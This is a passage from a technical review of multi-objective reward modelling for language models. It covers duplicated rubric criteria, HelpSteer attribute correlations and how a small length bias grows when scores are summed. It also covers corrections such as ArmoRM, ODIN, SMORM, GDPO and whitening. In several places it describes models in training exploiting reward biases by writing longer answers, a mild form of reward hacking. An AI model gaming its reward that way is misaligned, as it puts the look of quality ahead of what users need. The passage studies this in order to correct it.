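All these methods treat repetition as a fault, whereas *Many Voices, One Reward* treats agreement between roles as a sign that a criterion matters. Its roles are a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. The method normally keeps near-duplicate criteria. When a language model merged them in one test, accuracy fell by 5 to 15 points for every judge model on both benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-32B on JudgeBench, it fell from 65.1 to 57.1 percent.

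These are large losses, but removing repetition may not be the main cause. The model that merged the criteria also had instructions to remove conflicting ones, and it may have deleted useful content. A shorter rubric also produces more ties, because fewer scores are possible. Ten equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allow 11 scores, while five allow six. On RewardBench 2, one of the two benchmarks, a judgement is correct only if the right answer scores higher than every wrong one, so a tie between the right answer and a wrong one counts as an error.

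Another result in the same paper suggests that the variety of roles matters more than repetition. With Qwen2.5-3B, a rubric written once from a single general standpoint scored 40.9 percent on JudgeBench. Writing it five times from that standpoint and pooling the criteria raised the score to 45.1 percent, while using the five roles instead raised it to 55.1 percent. Five attempts from one standpoint should also repeat whatever the model considers important, but they produced less than a third of the gain from the five roles.

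A better test would merge the paraphrases but give the merged criterion their combined weight. If accuracy recovered, the repetition would have reflected the criterion's importance. If it didn't, merging must have lost something else, such as a distinction between two criteria that only looked alike.

Whitening falls between the two positions, because it counts four copies of a criterion as two, whether four roles wrote them or one.

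## Reward models with several scores: length counted more than once

Checking every answer against a rubric takes a judge model and a lot of computation. Many developers instead train a reward model, a neural network that predicts how people would rate an answer, and use its predictions to train a language model. Some reward models predict one overall score, while others predict several, such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which the developer combines into a total. A slight preference for long answers in each score can add up to a strong preference in the total.

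### Five ratings of one answer

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) contains 37,120 answers from a language model, which about 200 people rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness is the overall rating. Correctness means that the answer includes all the relevant facts and no errors, and coherence means that it is consistent and clear. Complexity is how much expertise it would take to write the answer, and verbosity is the amount of detail. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) contains 21,362 answers from stronger models, each rated by at least three people.

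| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Number of characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Helpfulness and correctness overlap much more with each other than either does with length. In HelpSteer2, two annotators' ratings of the same answer agreed at about 0.79 on both attributes, which implies a reliability of about 0.92 for the average of three annotators. Correcting the 0.94 correlation between helpfulness and correctness for that much measurement error gives a value above 1, which is impossible. The two ratings therefore probably correlate partly because they share errors, as one would expect when the same person gives both.

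To build a reward model from these ratings, Wang, Dong and colleagues added a final layer to a language model that turns its internal representation of an answer into five numbers. Training brings those numbers as close as possible to the human ratings. For some of their later training they combined three of the five:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Coherence has 24 percent of the weight, but if the predicted scores vary as the human ratings do, it accounts for only 7 to 11 percent of the variance in the total, depending on its correlation with correctness. This is mainly because coherence ratings vary about half as much as the other two. Nearly all the rest of the variance comes from two scores that are almost the same measurement. The weights may still be reasonable, because the developers chose them for how well they separated good answers from bad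 ones on a benchmark, not to express how much each attribute matters.

The formula leaves out verbosity, but length can still get into the total through the other scores.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose a reward model gives four scores, and each equals its own quality plus 0.2 times length. If the four qualities and length are all uncorrelated and have a variance of one, length explains about 4 percent of the variance in each score. The sum contains the four qualities plus 0.8 times length. Its variance is 4 + 0.64, so length now explains 14 percent. In general, with k scores that each contain b times length:

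length's share of the total's variance = kb² ÷ (1 + kb²)

| Number of scores | Length's coefficient in the sum | Correlation of the sum with length | Length's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 14% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.53 | 29% |
| 19 | 3.8 | 0.66 | 43% |

Averaging the scores instead of summing them doesn't help. Length's coefficient stays at 0.2, while the separate qualities partly cancel each other out.

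The bias grows fastest when the criteria otherwise overlap little. If the four qualities correlate at 0.5 with one another, what they have in common also adds up in the sum, and length's share is only 6 percent. If all four are the same quality, length's share stays at 4 percent. Removing overlap between criteria but leaving a bias that they all share therefore makes that bias a larger part of the total.

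Pairwise correlations are also a poor way to spot the problem. In the four-score example, any two scores correlate at just 0.04.

This matters for claims that a set of scores is independent. Miao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning*, make such a claim for a reward model called Similar, which scores each step that an AI agent takes on a computer or phone. Three of its five scores come from simulating several ways the agent might continue:

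- helpfulness, which is positive or negative depending on whether the step contributes to finishing the task
- odds of success, the proportion of simulated continuations that succeed
- efficiency, the reduction in the average number of remaining steps, divided by the length of the task

A language model scores the other two, task relevance and coherence with the previous step, as 0 or 1. In one worked example, a step in a three-step task gets 1/3 for helpfulness, 2/3 for odds of success, 1/3 for efficiency, and 1 for both relevance and coherence.

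The five scores measure different things, and a step can be relevant but wrong. But helpfulness and odds of success can't be statistically independent, because Miao and colleagues calculate the first partly from whether any simulated continuation succeeds and the second from how many do. The search that generates their training data then adds all five scores with equal weight.

Correlations can be moderate and still be too high to support the claim. Suppose all ten pairs of scores correlated at 0.47, which many people would call moderate. The other four scores would predict 37 percent of the variance in each one, and the effective number of criteria would be about 2.7. If a single shared component caused the correlations, it would account for 47 percent of the variance in each score but 82 percent of the variance in the total. Showing that every correlation is below 0.47 would rule out near-duplicates,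 but it wouldn't show that the scores are independent or that the total is free of double counting.

### Training on the total

Length's 14 percent share applies to a fixed set of answers. During training, a model can change its answers, and making them longer is often easier than making them more accurate.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for what happens when a model trains on a combined score. For a small training step of size η:

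change in an objective ≈ η × Cov(objective, combined score)

The covariance is calculated over the model's own answers to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. The same derivation works for any bounded property of an answer, including its length. In the four-score example, each quality has a covariance of 1 with the sum and length has 0.8, so length rises 80% as fast as each quality. With training on one score alone, length would rise a fifth as fast as the quality. With 19 scores, it rises 3.8 times as fast as each quality.

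The rule applies only at a given point in training, because the covariances change as the model learns. Once nearly every answer is coherent, coherence hardly varies and has little further effect on training, but answers can keep getting longer.

Rewards can also put too much weight on short answers. Lu and Jiang trained models on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. On small Qwen2.5 models, answers became shorter and clearer, but accuracy fell from its peak under nearly all of the nine established methods they tried for combining the rewards. With an ordinary weighted sum, accuracy finished 14.9 points below its peak. A method that raises an objective's weight when its covariance gets too low cut the drop to 10.1 points. Most of the same methods improved all three objectives on a Qwen3 model, so the loss of accuracy depends on the model as well as the rewards.

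### Subtracting verbosity

The first widely used corrections date from 2024. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model that gives 19 scores learned from eight datasets. A small network sets the weight of each score based on the prompt, so safety can count for more on a dangerous request than on a maths problem.

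They found that most of the scores were highly correlated with verbosity. Because the weights can't be negative, no choice of weights could cancel a bias that the scores shared. They therefore corrected each score first:

corrected score = score − λ × verbosity score

Each score has its own λ, chosen to make the corrected score's correlation with verbosity zero on a reference dataset. For an ordinary correlation, the right value is:

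λ = Cov(score, verbosity) ÷ Var(verbosity)

(Wang, Xiong and colleagues used rank correlation, which has no such simple formula.) If the verbosity score measured length perfectly, λ would be 0.2 for each score in the four-score example, and the subtraction would remove length completely.

The right λ depends on the dataset. The λ for helpfulness, calculated from the human ratings, would be 0.27 in HelpSteer but 0.10 in HelpSteer2. Using 0.27 on HelpSteer2 would change the correlation between helpfulness and verbosity from 0.06 to −0.10, turning a mild preference for detail into a slightly stronger preference against it. A fixed λ may also be wrong for the new kinds of answers a model produces during training.

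The subtraction also doesn't remove other overlap. Verbosity explains less than half a percent of the variance in HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, so removing it would leave the 0.94 correlation between helpfulness and correctness almost unchanged.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers. The single-score model it was built from scored 83.6, and a HelpSteer2 reward model more than 40 times its size scored 89.3. These results don't show how much the length correction contributed, because ArmoRM also had more scores, more data and weights that vary with the prompt.

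### Separate outputs for length and quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tackled the problem while training the reward model. ODIN has two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and their sum has to predict which of two answers people preferred:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(Q_A + L_A − Q_B − L_B))

Q and L are the two outputs for each answer. Training also minimises a penalty:

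penalty = |correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length

The penalty is lowest, at −1, when the quality output is uncorrelated with length and the length output is perfectly correlated with it. Another term pushes the two outputs to use different parts of the network's internal representation. The developer then discards the length output and trains the language model on the quality output alone.

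The quality output's correlation with length was −0.03, and its accuracy on held-out pairs was 69.2 percent, compared with 70.1 for an ordinary reward model. That small overall loss combines a larger loss and a gain:

| Pairs in which people preferred | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| The longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| The shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

People preferred the longer answer in 66 percent of the test pairs. These figures imply that the ordinary model picked the longer answer about 78 percent of the time and ODIN about 73 percent. ODIN still picked the longer answer more often than people did, even though the correlation between its score and length was close to zero. One possible reason is that the penalty uses answers to many prompts together, while each test pair compares two answers to the same prompt. A score can be uncorrelated with length across many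 prompts and still favour the longer of two answers to one prompt.

At similar answer lengths, language models trained with ODIN did better than those trained with the ordinary reward model, according to both GPT-4 and a small group of students. ODIN also did better than a simple penalty on the number of words.

### When the longer answer is better

Zero correlation with length is the right target only if length has nothing to do with quality. HelpSteer's definition of correctness requires all the relevant facts, and more facts usually take more words. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that people may prefer longer answers because those contain more relevant information. Ignoring this link between length and quality could partly explain ODIN's 4.4-point loss on pairs where people preferred the longer answer.

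The price has a simple upper limit on accuracy. If true quality correlates with length at c, no score that is uncorrelated with length can correlate with quality at more than:

√(1 − c²)

In HelpSteer2, the correlation between helpfulness and verbosity is c = 0.06, which gives a limit of 0.998, so removing length loses almost nothing. In HelpSteer, c is 0.26 and the limit is 0.97. The limit falls to 0.80 when c = 0.6, which seems plausible for requests such as "explain every step". An average over all prompts can hide such cases.

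The ideal correction would remove only the part of the length effect that people wouldn't endorse. Suppose each extra unit of length adds 0.3 to quality but raises the score by 0.5. The correction should subtract 0.2 per unit, but making the correlation zero subtracts the full 0.5. To separate the two parts, someone would need more than the correlation between scores and length. They would have to compare answers with the same content at different lengths, or decide how long a good answer to each prompt should be.

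*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. Its length reward compares an answer's length with the average for successful answers to the same prompt. Shorter answers get full marks, and longer ones lose marks gradually. This is more sensible than a single standard for every question, though the reference lengths come from the original model, whose answers may have been wordy.

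### Combining one score with several

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ODIN under harder conditions in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They trained reward models on one collection of prompts and used them on another. They treated a larger reward model, trained on the second collection, as the gold standard for checking the results.

When they used ODIN to pick the best of up to 405 answers, the gold scores rose modestly. When they trained a language model on ODIN's scores, the gold scores fell. They concluded that correcting for length alone isn't enough. That seems likely, since a model can exploit many other biases, but the gold scores come from another reward model. If that model favors long answers, it would give lower scores to answers selected or trained with ODIN, because ODIN removes that bias.

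Their own method, SMORM, uses one network with two sets of outputs. The first gives a single score and learns from pairs of answers in a dataset called Skywork80K. The second gives several attribute scores and learns from HelpSteer2 ratings. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

loss = −log(chance given to the preferred answer) + (predicted ratings − human ratings)²

Joint training is meant to let each kind of data improve the representation that both sets of outputs use, since preference pairs are plentiful but crude and attribute ratings are detailed but scarce. In the same tests, SMORM beat ODIN and the other methods. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models worked less well. When picking the best answer, the average did worse than an ordinary single-score model because the multi-score model was weaker. Given the same attribute ratings, a jointly trained 7-billion-parameter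 model outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline.

SMORM's single score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores. Zhang, Liu and colleagues explain this overlap with a proof that, under certain conditions, a high single score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. The attribute ratings were useful for training the network, but including the attribute scores in the total afterwards added little.

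This suggests training the reward model on overlapping scores but leaving them out of the reward. Doing so also avoids rewarding answers simply for being wordy, which happens if the reward averages all five HelpSteer2 attributes, because one of them is verbosity.

### Normalising each reward separately

Recent work has moved from the reward model to the step where training combines the rewards. GRPO, the method used with rubric rewards, adds up an answer's rewards before standardising the total within its group. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order. They standardise each reward within the group first, and then add:

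combined advantage = w₁(r₁ − mean₁) ÷ SD₁ + w₂(r₂ − mean₂) ÷ SD₂ + …

A final step rescales the result across the whole batch of prompts.

Suppose a group has two answers scored on two yes-or-no rewards, and the first answer earns neither. Under GRPO, the second answer gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Under GDPO, its advantage is 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that GDPO improved training on tool use, maths and coding, with up to 6.3 percent higher accuracy on a maths competition.

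The larger advantage is right if the two rewards measure separate achievements, such as a correct answer and a usable format. If both check for the same thing in different words, the 1.41 is double counting, which happened not to show up under GRPO in this small group.

Normalising each score separately, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, changes its scale but not its correlation with the other scores. In the four-score example, length still makes up 14 percent of the total. In the HelpSteer2 formula, giving the three scores equal spread would raise coherence's share of the variance from 7–11 percent to roughly 15–20 percent, closer to its weight, but helpfulness and correctness would still correlate at 0.94.

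GDPO can even increase the influence of length. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call software tools. Their length reward varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among answers that passed the basic check. When all the answers to a prompt pass, GDPO stretches these trivial differences to the same spread as a real difference in accuracy.

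Two groups have tried adding whitening to remove the correlation as well. Bai and colleagues measure how much independent information remains in the sum of two correlated rewards as 1 ÷ (1 + |ρ|), where ρ is their correlation. For helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2, this gives 0.51, close to the 0.5 for two identical rewards. On an instruction-following test, their smaller model scored 78.6 percent with GDPO, 81.3 with whitening added, and 83.6 with whitening and a different normalisation method. On a creative writing test, the full method scored 21.5, lower than GDPO's 24.0.

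Olaleye and colleagues got less encouraging results. With three rewards, whitening (together with a change in normalisation) raised the training reward by 3.8 percent over GDPO in all seven runs, but accuracy on new prompts was 43.8 percent compared with 44.6, which is within chance. With four rewards it was about 3 points lower. They also worked out when whitening turns a reward upside down. If two rewards have weights a and b, with a larger than b, the lighter one gets a negative weight once their correlation exceeds:

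2ab ÷ (a² + b²)

With HelpSteer2's weights of 0.8 and 0.65, the threshold is a correlation of 0.98, and helpfulness and correctness would fall just below it. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.8, and training would lower the score with the smaller weight. In a maths experiment with weights of 1 and 0.3, the average reward for correct format fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Olaleye and colleagues recommend merging near-duplicate rewards or leaving them unwhitened.

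In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) object to the weighted sum because it lets brevity make up for a wrong answer. They rank the objectives, with correctness first and conciseness last, and train a specialist model for each objective or group of objectives. The model in training then learns from the specialist for the first objective on which its answer falls short. With four specialists, their method kept about 90 percent of the accuracy gain, compared with about 57 percent for the next-best method tested. As with minimum requirements, duplicates do less harm in such a ranking, because an answer earns nothing extra for meeting a paraphrase of an objective it already meets.
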